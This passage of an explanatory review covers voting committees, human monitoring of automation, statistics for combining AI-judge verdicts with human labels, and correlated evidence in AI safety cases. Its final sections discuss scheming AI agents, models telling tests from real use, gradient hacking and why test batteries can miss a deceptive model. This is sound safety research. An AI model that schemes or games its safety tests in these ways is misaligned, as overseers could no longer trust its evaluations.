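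Nicola Persico's *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (2004) considers a committee's voting rule as well as its size. If three reviewers must all approve a patch, each one's vote matters only when the other two approve. If those two checked the patch, it is 84.5% likely to be good, and still 70% likely if the third reviewer also checks it and thinks it is bad. So if approving a bad patch is as harmful as rejecting a good one, the third reviewer might as well approve without looking. Persico found that a very high approval threshold can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough, and that the best committee size is limited even when information takes little effort to get.

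Yukio Koriyama and Balázs Szentes are more optimistic about large committees. In *A Resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2009), members decide separately whether to gather information, then pool what they have and make the best decision it allows. The model still has a best committee size, but any larger committee uses information more efficiently than one two members below the best size. An oversized committee therefore does little harm in their model.

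Accuracy depends mainly on what idle members do. In the table above, they vote at random and dilute the votes of the people who checked. If they abstained instead, even an unlimited group would be right about 69% of the time. If the group named three people to check and ignored everyone else, accuracy would stay at 78.4% at any group size.

*Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) studies a committee and a lobbyist who wants it to approve a policy and can supply evidence about that policy. The best arrangement is to let the most demanding member decide alone. The lobbyist then provides enough evidence to satisfy that member, and nobody on the committee has to gather more. A software contributor who wants a patch merged is in a similar position to the lobbyist. The result assumes that the lobbyist must publish the results of the test they choose, so it doesn't apply if contributors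 can hide bad results.

### Pairs of people monitoring automation

If one person misses 30% of an automated system's failures, two people working independently with the same care should both miss only 9%. Experiments suggest that real pairs can miss a much larger share.

In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flight tasks, using an automated aid that sometimes failed. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the aid didn't report, and as likely to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. Training about these errors made participants less likely to follow contradicted advice, but no less likely to miss unreported problems. The comparison doesn't show why having a second person didn't help. Crew members may have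 checked less, influenced each other or overlooked the same things.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Dietlind Cymek directly measured how often participants checked an automated process while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner checked less often and detected fewer failures than those who worked alone. The theory of shared effort predicts this result, although people may also relax for reasons other than calculating whose vote will matter.

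### Which safeguards have support

The evidence most strongly supports collecting each contributor's first answer privately. This prevents cascades, and in most of the AI experiments, voting on these answers matched or beat debate at lower cost. Most of those experiments used small models from 2024 and 2025, so teams with stronger models should run the comparison themselves, which they can do cheaply by saving every first answer before discussion begins. They can also use the saved answers to measure how correlated the contributors' errors were before they influenced one another.

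If a discussion follows, it should focus on evidence, and the team should treat the revised answers as one joint judgment instead of several new votes. If reviewers have to speak in turn, the most senior should go last.

There are good theoretical reasons to record where evidence came from, but so far the experiments that support doing so have mainly used artificial documents. Even a simple list of the files, test runs and earlier reports that each reviewer used would reveal the most obvious double counting.

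Making named reviewers responsible follows from the theory of effort, and some direct evidence supports it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they knew they would be accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants worked alone, so the study doesn't show that accountability restores the full value of a second reviewer. A team can also give each reviewer a different part of a patch to check, so that nobody can assume someone else has covered it, but then reviewers can't catch each other's mistakes.

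## Combining cheap AI judgments with scarce human ones

Naming a responsible reviewer for every check works only if there are enough people, and AI systems produce far more work than people can review. A team with 10,000 AI verdicts and time for a few hundred human ones can use the human verdicts to measure how far off the AI's average is, or to overrule the AI on particular items. These two uses require sending different items to people.

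### What a human label is worth

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid people to decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. A human label cost 8.3 cents, and one from GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. The human annotators often disagreed, scoring 0.43 to 0.49 on an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 56% to 69% of the time on contested topics and over 90% on clear ones.

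Some of this disagreement is error. An expert who relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the earlier labels agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the annotators had been unanimous. People also make some of the same errors, and Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to only about four to six independent votes.

But disagreement can also reflect differences of opinion. Annotators agreed more on whether a comment mentioned immigrants than on whether it portrayed them negatively, and people with different politics may judge negativity differently. A majority label then shows only which opinion is more common, even if more labels are collected.

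In a study by Hakimi and colleagues, human labels were more useful for testing classifiers than for training them. Small classifiers trained on 24,774 comments that GPT-5.2 labelled for $28 beat classifiers trained on 3,800 human-labelled comments that cost $316. This happened only when the researchers gave GPT-5.2 the same two questions as the annotators, one about the topic and one about hostility. The researchers still needed human labels to find out which classifiers were better.

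### When one model matches several people

If the goal is to learn what a group of people thinks on average, a model's guess can be better than asking a few of them. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. They compared the guesses with the answers of at least 50 members of each group. For k estimates averaged together, the expected squared error is

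bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Here V is the variance of one estimate around its own average, and γ is the correlation between two estimates' errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows.

Suppose 30% of women find a comment toxic. One randomly chosen woman's yes or no is an unbiased estimate of that share, with a variance of 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7). Averaging five women's answers gives an expected squared error of 0.042. A model that always guesses 50% has almost no variance but a bias of 0.2, or 20 percentage points, so its squared error is 0.04, about the same as for five women. Asking fifty women reduces the typical error to 6.5 points, but asking the model again won't reduce its error.

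In the experiment, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. This is due as much to the little information in a few yes-or-no answers as to the model's skill.

The advantage was smaller or absent for narrower groups. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, the model's error rose as groups became more specific and was generally larger for less common racial groups. People also did better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Models often gave worse estimates when they reasoned first, because they tended to apply a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say.

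### Correcting an AI average

A small human sample can remove the bias from a large number of AI verdicts. The team averages the AI's verdicts, estimates their mean error on items that people have also judged, and subtracts it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write it as

estimate = average AI verdict on N items + average of (human − AI) on n other items

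variance = Var(AI)/N + Var(human − AI)/n

Suppose an AI judge flags 28% of 10,000 patches as bad. Engineers then check another 200 patches, chosen at random, which the AI also judges:

| | Engineer: bad | Engineer: good |
|---|---|---|
| AI: bad | 34 | 26 |
| AI: good | 6 | 134 |

On these 200, the AI flags 30% and the engineers 20%, so the AI overstates the failure rate by 10 points. The corrected estimate is 28% − 10%, or 18%.

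The corrected estimate has a variance of 0.202/10,000 + 0.15/200, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points. The engineers' verdicts alone give an estimate of 20%, also with a standard error of 2.8 points, so the 10,000 AI verdicts barely improve precision. This is because the correction is estimated from only 200 patches, and the gap between the AI's and engineers' verdicts varies from patch to patch nearly as much as the engineers' verdicts do.

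A partial correction works better. It moves a share λ of the way from the human-only estimate to the corrected one. The best share is

λ = Cov(human, AI) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(AI))

and the variance becomes

Var(human)/n × (1 − R²/(1 + n/N))

where R is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the human ones. Unlike the error correlation ρ, a high R is good, because it means that the AI predicts what people would say. In the example, R² is 0.36 and λ is 0.51. The estimate is then 19.0% with a standard error of 2.3 points, as precise as about 310 engineer verdicts without the AI.

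The method doesn't require an accurate AI, but the 200 patches that engineers review must be a random sample. If they choose patches that look suspicious, the measured error won't apply to the rest. The method also treats human verdicts as correct, so any mistakes that engineers tend to share will remain in the estimate.

Another option is the earlier correction for false alarms, which divides by the difference between two flagging rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds on this idea by including a judge's true- and false-positive rates in the estimate and letting these rates vary by type of output.

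### How many human reviews are enough

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the variance formula into a way to plan a study. Researchers often compare an AI judge with people on a small sample, report good agreement, and then discard the human ratings. Kim keeps them in the final estimate. If a study without AI would need n* human reviews, then N items with AI ratings reduce the number to

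n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²))

People review n of the same N items. The table shows how many reviews match the precision of 200 human reviews without AI.

| R² | 400 AI ratings | 2,000 AI ratings | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

The team needs at least n*(1 − R²) human reviews, however many AI ratings it buys. When R² is 0.7, going from 400 AI ratings to 2,000 saves 28 human reviews, and buying more than 2,000 saves at most five more.

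R² has to be estimated from a pilot study. If the pilot estimate is 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, 65 human reviews combined with 2,000 AI ratings are only about as precise as 126 human reviews, instead of the expected 200. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low value.

R² can also differ between kinds of item. In one of Kim's examples, it is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The most efficient plan is for humans to review 33 items from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Reviewing both halves at the same rate would take about 101 reviews, which is only slightly more.

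### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that when an AI judge is no better than the model it evaluates, using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed to measure the model's score. This is usually the case when a new model may be stronger than every available judge.

The theorem assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that the human-labelled items are a random sample. The estimate must be unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes, and it can't use the content of the items to predict which ones the judge gets wrong. "No better" means that the judge agrees with the true verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly. Under these conditions R² can't exceed 0.5. An unbiased estimate can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − R²), so the limit is a factor of two.

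Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes 10 mistakes. If all 10 are false alarms, the judge flags 20 answers, half of which are wrong. R² is then 0.44, and the human labels give the same precision as 1.8 times as many labels used alone. If the judge instead misses five wrong answers and raises five false alarms, R² falls to 0.20 and the factor to 1.25. A judge that approves every answer also makes 10 mistakes and so agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but it is useless because it gives right and wrong answers the same verdict.

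High agreement is therefore a poor guide to how much human work a judge can save. It also doesn't guarantee that the judge ranks models correctly. A judge with 95% agreement can overrate one model by 5 points and underrate another by 5, so without a correction, only differences above 10 points are certain to be real.

In practice, the savings were often well below the limit. On MMLU's exam questions, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the factor came close to two for some models when GPT-4 was the judge. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings, but the factor stayed below two when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

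These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. Larger savings are therefore possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the model is weak. In the patch example, the judge misjudges 16% of patches and the coding model fails on about 20%, so the limit is 2.5, although the actual factor is only about 1.6.

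### One label or several

When people's labels are noisy, a team can ask several people about each item or spread the same number of labels over more items. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied this choice for finding out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate. They proved that one label per item is best if the budget is large enough. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of smaller budgets and accuracies and found no exception.

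If each label is right with probability q, noise shrinks the measured difference between the classifiers to 2q − 1 times the true one. Taking the majority of three labels per item multiplies the measured difference by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Using those labels to cover three times as many items instead reduces chance variation by a factor of √3, about 1.73, which is a larger improvement.

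The proof assumes that labels are better than chance on every item and that their mistakes don't favour the worse classifier. The second condition can fail if the worse classifier learned from the same faulty labels. Dorner and Hardt also make exceptions when new items are expensive or the team needs the exact accuracy. With 80% accurate labels, for example, a classifier that is right 90% of the time would appear right only 74% of the time. They recommend collecting several labels for each item in a small first sample to see where people disagree and whether the instructions need work.

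### Which items to send to people

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, add prices to the problem. If the AI's scores are calibrated, the best share of items for people to check, chosen at random, is

share = √((AI price / human price) × (1 − R²) / R²)

In the patch example, calibration means replacing each AI verdict with the probability that the patch is bad, which is 57% if the AI flagged it and 4% if it didn't. At 24 cents per AI verdict and $30 per engineer verdict, engineers should check about 12% of patches.

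The team can improve its estimate by checking uncertain items more often. The ideal probability of checking an item is proportional to the square root of the AI's expected squared error on it, up to a maximum of 100%. To keep the estimate unbiased, the team divides each human correction by the probability that the item was checked. For example, if a patch had an 8% chance of selection, its correction counts 12.5 times.

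| Plan | Patches checked by engineers | Cost for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers only | all | 100 |
| Same chance for every patch | 12% | 73 |
| 18% of flagged patches, 8% of the others | 11% | 61 |

Every item needs some chance of being selected for human review, even if the AI seems certain about it. Otherwise, mistakes on such items could never affect the estimate.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often GPT-4 answered people's chatbot questions better than Claude 2.1 did. The method needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of 5 points. But both judges in this test were AI models. The expensive judge was a set of calls to Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small model trained to imitate Gemini. On a question-answering task with real human labels, the method still saved money, but focusing on uncertain items was little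 better than selecting items at random, because the AI estimated its own uncertainty too poorly.

A similar approach works with two kinds of human reviewer, experts and crowd workers. *Efficient model performance evaluation using a combination of expert and crowd-sourced labels* reports that combining their labels cut labelling costs by 42% for one production model, with no loss of precision.

### Escalating uncertain cases

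To get individual verdicts right, a team can accept the AI's confident verdicts and send the rest to human reviewers. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set the confidence threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with human ones at a chosen rate.

The method uses a few hundred human-labelled items. It starts with a very strict threshold for accepting AI verdicts and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels and computes a 90% upper bound on the true disagreement rate. If 33 of 300 accepted verdicts disagree, the observed rate is 11% and the upper bound is about 14%. The threshold can keep falling as long as the bound stays within the target, say 15%. At least 90% of the time, a threshold chosen this way meets the target on new items of the same kind.

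Jung and colleagues measure an AI judge's confidence by showing it examples of several annotators' preferences and having it imitate each annotator. Confidence is high when the imitations agree. The cheapest judge goes first, and a stronger one takes over if confidence is too low. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

In a test on chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement with people, this system judged 63% of the items and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. When GPT-4 judged every item, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time. Accepting GPT-4's judgments whenever its confidence was at least 85% met the target in only 0.1% of trials.

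The items left for people are also harder for people to judge. With a target of 90%, an average of 81.5% of annotators shared the majority view on items without a verdict, compared with 90.2% on the others. An escalated case may therefore need more than one person's answer.

### Mistakes that never reach a person

Another common rule is to send an item to a person only when the models disagree. Kohli argues that correlated errors make this rule unreliable. The table shows results for three models with an accuracy of 0.7 and the same Beta mixture as in earlier sections, assuming that people decide every item sent to them correctly.

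| Error correlation | Items sent to people | Errors that remain | Agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 2.7% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 7.0% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 12.2% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 23.8% | 27% |

As correlation between the models rises, more errors get through, but the system appears to improve because the models agree more often and people have less to do. The team can't see the extra errors in its records, because nobody has checked the items the models agreed on.

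Larger panels are unanimous less often, so sending every split item to human reviewers misses fewer errors but gives the reviewers more work. Kohli's nine judges split on 681 of 1,000 MNLI items. Human review of those items would catch 251 of the panel's 280 errors and miss the other 29. If the judges erred independently, it would miss practically none.

Adding a different kind of judge doesn't necessarily help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, which belongs to a separate class of judges called decision models, so passing cases from one kind to the other gained little. Confidence thresholds also let errors through. With a target of 85% agreement, up to 15% of accepted verdicts can be wrong, and no person sees them.

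### Auditing the agreed cases

To detect errors the models share, a team can send human reviewers a random sample of the cases on which the models agree. If 9% of agreed verdicts are wrong, as in Kohli's panel, reviewers who check 100 cases would find about nine mistakes, and the team could estimate the error rate with a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. If reviewers check 300 cases and find no mistakes, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

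How many agreed items to audit depends on the aim. In Kohli's panel, the majority was wrong on 37% of split items. To measure the panel's overall accuracy, people would check agreed items about 60% as often as split ones under the square-root rule. To correct individual verdicts, people should review split items first, because a review is four times as likely to find a mistake there as in an agreed item. At $30 per review, a check is worthwhile if a wrong verdict costs more than about $81 for a split item or about $330 for an agreed one.

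An audit of 5% of agreed cases directly corrects only about 5% of the mistakes among them. The audit is more useful when the mistakes have a common cause. If three audited patches fail because the models did not account for a configuration file, the team can search all the agreed patches for changes that involve that file.

The engineer auditing a patch shouldn't know what the models decided, because people tend to check less carefully when others have already checked. Even then, the engineer may miss the same bug the models missed, so a few of the audited patches should get a much longer review or new tests.

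## Combining evidence about whether an AI system is safe

An engineer who audits a patch can usually find out whether it works, but a developer deciding whether to release a powerful AI system may not be able to find out beforehand whether it is safe. A dangerous system might behave well in every test and cause harm only after release, so the developer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as test results, experiments on other models and expert opinions.

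In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the safety research. Today's agents would work with people to align the next generation, that is, to make it pursue the goals its developers intend. Together they would estimate the probability that the new agents are *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate was low enough, the developers would deploy the new agents, which would then help assess their successors.

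### How a safety estimate could mislead

The argument assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming. It then runs as follows:

1. The developers need an estimate of the risk that is both low and well calibrated.
2. Making the estimate takes judgments that have no clear marking scheme and on which people err systematically. Researchers must decide how much a stand-in measure, such as an honesty test, reveals about behaviour after release. They must also combine many results whose errors may overlap.
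3. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
4. In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here, developers might release a dangerous system before anyone notices.
5. Agents must therefore make these judgments well from the start, and researchers don't yet have a training method that ensures this.

An estimate can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound, because the studies can be combined badly. Bowkis and colleagues give three reasons why the studies' uncertainties overlap. The AI agents share training data, training methods and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Human reviewers share biases. And the studies may share methods and assumptions, as when ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

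Bowkis and colleagues predict that AI research will overlap more than human research does, since copies of one model may produce much of it, but they haven't measured this. Agents can also produce far more studies, which makes the connections between studies harder to trace. Kohli's results are consistent with that prediction, since the AI judges appeared to share more of their errors than the human annotators did. But those judges were labelling sentences, which is much simpler than research. AI reviewers may not help much, since AI judges tend to favour models that resemble them.

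As with panels of models, checking studies in pairs can miss some of the overlap in their errors. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and any two are both wrong 1% of the time, as they would be if independent. All three could still be wrong 1% of the time, ten times as often as three fully independent studies would be.

### Ten tests and one assumption

Suppose a safe system passes each of ten tests with probability 0.9, and an unsafe one passes each with probability 0.3. All the tests rely on one assumption, perhaps that the system can't tell a test from real use. The assumption is false with probability 0.1, in which case an unsafe system also passes each test with probability 0.9.

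Overall, an unsafe system passes any one test with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.36. A single pass therefore multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 0.9 / 0.36, or 2.5. Someone who treats the tests as independent would multiply ten of these factors and conclude that ten passes favour safety by 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500 to 1. The correct calculation compares how likely safe and unsafe systems are to pass all ten:

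0.9¹⁰ / (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰) = 10.0

An unsafe system almost never passes ten valid tests. If one does pass them all, the assumption is almost certainly false.

More generally, let q be the chance that the assumption is false, and let a and b be the pass rates of safe and unsafe systems when it is true. Then n passes multiply the odds of safety by

1 / (q + (1 − q)(b/a)ⁿ)

As n grows, the second term in the denominator disappears, leaving a ceiling of 1/q.

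| Tests passed | Odds factor, treated as independent | Correct odds factor | Contribution of the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | × 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | × 2.0 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 7.5 | × 1.5 |
| 5 | 98 | 9.6 | × 1.07 |
| 10 | 9,537 | 10.0 | × 1.0003 |
| No limit | no limit | 10 | × 1 |

If the system had a 50% chance of being unsafe before testing, ten passes reduce that chance to 9%, whereas treating the tests as independent gives 0.01%. If the chance was 5% before testing, it falls to about 0.5%. However many tests the system passes, getting from 5% to 0.01% would require an assumption with no more than about a 0.2% chance of being false.

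A clean record also makes the assumption less credible. If the system is initially equally likely to be safe or unsafe, ten passes raise the probability that the assumption is false from 10% to 18%, because an unsafe system would rarely pass all ten times if the assumption were true.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found a more extreme case in a model of software testing where testers rely on an *oracle*, a procedure that decides whether each output is correct. In one example, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence that the software met its reliability target from 99.6% to 66.8%, and raised the chance that the oracle was faulty from 0.6% to 47%. Littlewood and Wright searched for numbers that would produce such results and took no position on how often they arise in practice.

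### Why splitting the question is not enough

Several proposals for supervising advanced AI break a hard question into parts that people can judge. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person can settle it by judging one disputed step. This suits deductive arguments, which fail if any step is false.

A safety estimate can be wrong even when each judgment that goes into it is right. Someone who examined each of the ten tests separately would correctly say that a pass counts for a factor of 2.5, but multiplying the ten factors together would give a result almost a thousand times too high.

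The arithmetic works if each person instead judges how much a test adds to the earlier ones, as in the last column of the table. But the person judging the tenth test must then understand what it shares with the other nine, so the question is no longer small and separate. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods don't provide a satisfactory way to combine correlated parts.

When every part of a safety argument must hold, positive correlation between the parts makes the conclusion more likely to be true than a calculation assuming independence suggests. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which has seven components that must all hold. If the components are independent, reaching 95% confidence overall requires about 99.3% confidence in each, since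 0.993⁷ is 95.2%. Whatever the correlations, the total doubt is at most the sum of the seven doubts of 0.7%, or 4.9%, so overall confidence is at least 95.1%. If the components always fail together, it is 99.3%. Ignoring positive correlation produces false confidence when several results support the same claim.

### Mapping shared assumptions

One proposed remedy is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram showing which variables depend on which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends these networks for assessing AI systems and notes that engineers have used them for some NASA spacecraft. Bowkis and colleagues also say they might help, citing *Assurance 2.0* by Bloomfield and Rushby (2020).

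For the ten tests, the network needs a node for the shared assumption, with an arrow from it to each test. Software can then calculate the correct 10 to 1. Without that node, the same software will give 9,500 to 1. A network therefore helps with known dependence but can't reveal an assumption that everyone has overlooked.

The probabilities are also hard to obtain. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that people can rarely give credible values for the full tables, and recommended trying a range of values to see which ones matter. Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds, with language models as the experts. Using models makes the process easier to repeat, but models that share errors can agree on a wrong probability every time.

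One wrong probability can more than double an estimate of risk, as an example in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) shows. The paper describes a network in which one specification determines both what a program does and how the oracle judges it, so a mistake in the specification can cause a fault and also hide it. The paper reports that an incorrect program passes its tests 33.1% of the time, or 13.3% if testing goes ahead only when the specification looks testable. But its printed tables imply 13.7% and 7.6%. The reported figures are correct only if a faulty oracle passes an incorrect program 86% of the time, instead of the printed 30%. The probabilities were invented for illustration.

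Building a network also takes time. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that applying one network method to an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence takes 14 hours on average, assuming five minutes per piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each of the other decisions. The estimate leaves out links between separate pieces of evidence. An argument of this size has about 130 pieces of evidence, which form more than 8,000 pairs, so spending 30 seconds on each pair would add about 70 hours.

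Some critics doubt that numbers belong in safety arguments. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods, five of which use Bayesian networks, and got implausible results from all of them by altering the original examples. In one case, they cut confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, and confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this shows a weakness of generic networks, which don't reflect the particular argument. Their own method would lower confidence in the system's safety to 0.009%, and they would reject such an argument as unsound before calculating anything.

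### Fewer studies or different assumptions

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies, which they call a *compactification*. A second agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The accuracy of its predictions would measure how good the compactification is. People could then check a few studies carefully instead of skimming hundreds.

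In the ten-test example, this would lose little, since three passes give 7.5 to 1, but it wouldn't raise the ceiling. Even a single test that unsafe systems pass only 1% of the time when the assumption holds would give 9.1 to 1. The proposed scoring has a similar weakness, because a compactification scores well by reproducing the original conclusions, including any that come from a shared mistake. Asking an agent to pick the most important existing papers would avoid writing new ones, but the developers would have to trust its choice.

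Using tests that rely on different assumptions raises the ceiling. The next table divides the same ten tests into groups, each relying on its own assumption. Each assumption has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others.

| Arrangement of the ten tests | Odds factor after ten passes |
|---|---|
| One assumption for all ten | 10 |
| Two groups of five | 93 |
| Five groups of two | 3,125 |
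| A separate assumption for each | 9,537 |

The calculation that assumes independence is right only in the last row. In practice, the assumptions may be related to each other. If two groups' assumptions are false together 3% of the time instead of 1%, the factor for two groups of five falls from 93 to 33.

Littlewood and Wright studied the same effect by combining testing with a formal check of a program against its specification. In one example, each method alone left a 12% doubt about the program's reliability, and together they left 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%. In another example, the specification and the oracle used to judge test results were more likely to be right or wrong together. The check alone left a 12% doubt, testing alone left 7.4%, and the two together left 6.2%, so adding the check to testing reduced the doubt only slightly.

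In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend multiplying the doubts left by two lines of evidence only when the lines are independent. If the lines overlap heavily, they rely on the stronger one. For example, if testing gives 95% confidence and inspecting the code gives 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%. If the lines are independent, these multiply to 0.5%, giving 99.5% confidence. They then multiply this by their confidence that the two lines are independent and sufficient. If that is 90%, the result is 89.5%, lower than the confidence from testing alone. This is too severe if overlap is the only concern, because testing would still support 95% confidence if the lines overlapped completely. Giving 90% weight to the 99.5% figure and 10% weight to the 95% figure yields about 99%.

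A developer can also test the assumption directly. Researchers sometimes create a *model organism*, a model that they deliberately train to misbehave, and see whether their tests catch it. If catching it reduced the chance that the assumption was false from 10% to 2%, the ten existing passes would favour safety by 50 to 1. No number of further tests based on the original assumption could achieve that. But researchers would still have to judge whether a model made unsafe on purpose resembles one that became unsafe by accident.

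### Objections and replies

Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research also contains shared errors, but they expect reviewers to find unfamiliar mistakes harder to spot. For instance, an AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Reviewers may also have to rush if agents produce a lot of work.

Another argument is that science often corrects itself. Physicists once widely believed that an aether carried light, until experiments helped overturn the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this process works well where people can test ideas safely, but they worry that a mistaken safety estimate could lead to a catastrophe before anyone corrects it.

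Jan Leike's 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* defends automation on different grounds. Leike argues that people only need to build an automated researcher that can help with the next step, rather than solve alignment once and for all, and that success with current systems is some evidence about future ones. He also warns that success on "easy mode" doesn't guarantee success later.

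Bowkis and colleagues concede that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning. But evidence from one generation may not apply to the next. A new system might learn *gradient hacking*, in which a model manipulates its own training. Many studies that had ruled this out would then fail together. In the ten-test example, q could rise sharply between generations while the test results stayed the same.

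The strength of the whole argument also depends on how often assessors would overlook shared assumptions. Someone who knew about the assumption in the example would calculate 10 to 1 and could make a sensible decision. Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring how well agents predict groups of correlated events, and testing them on research problems that people solved only after the agents' training data ended. Poor results would support their argument, but good results would be harder to interpret because agents might do worse on questions that nobody can check than on problems that people have solved.
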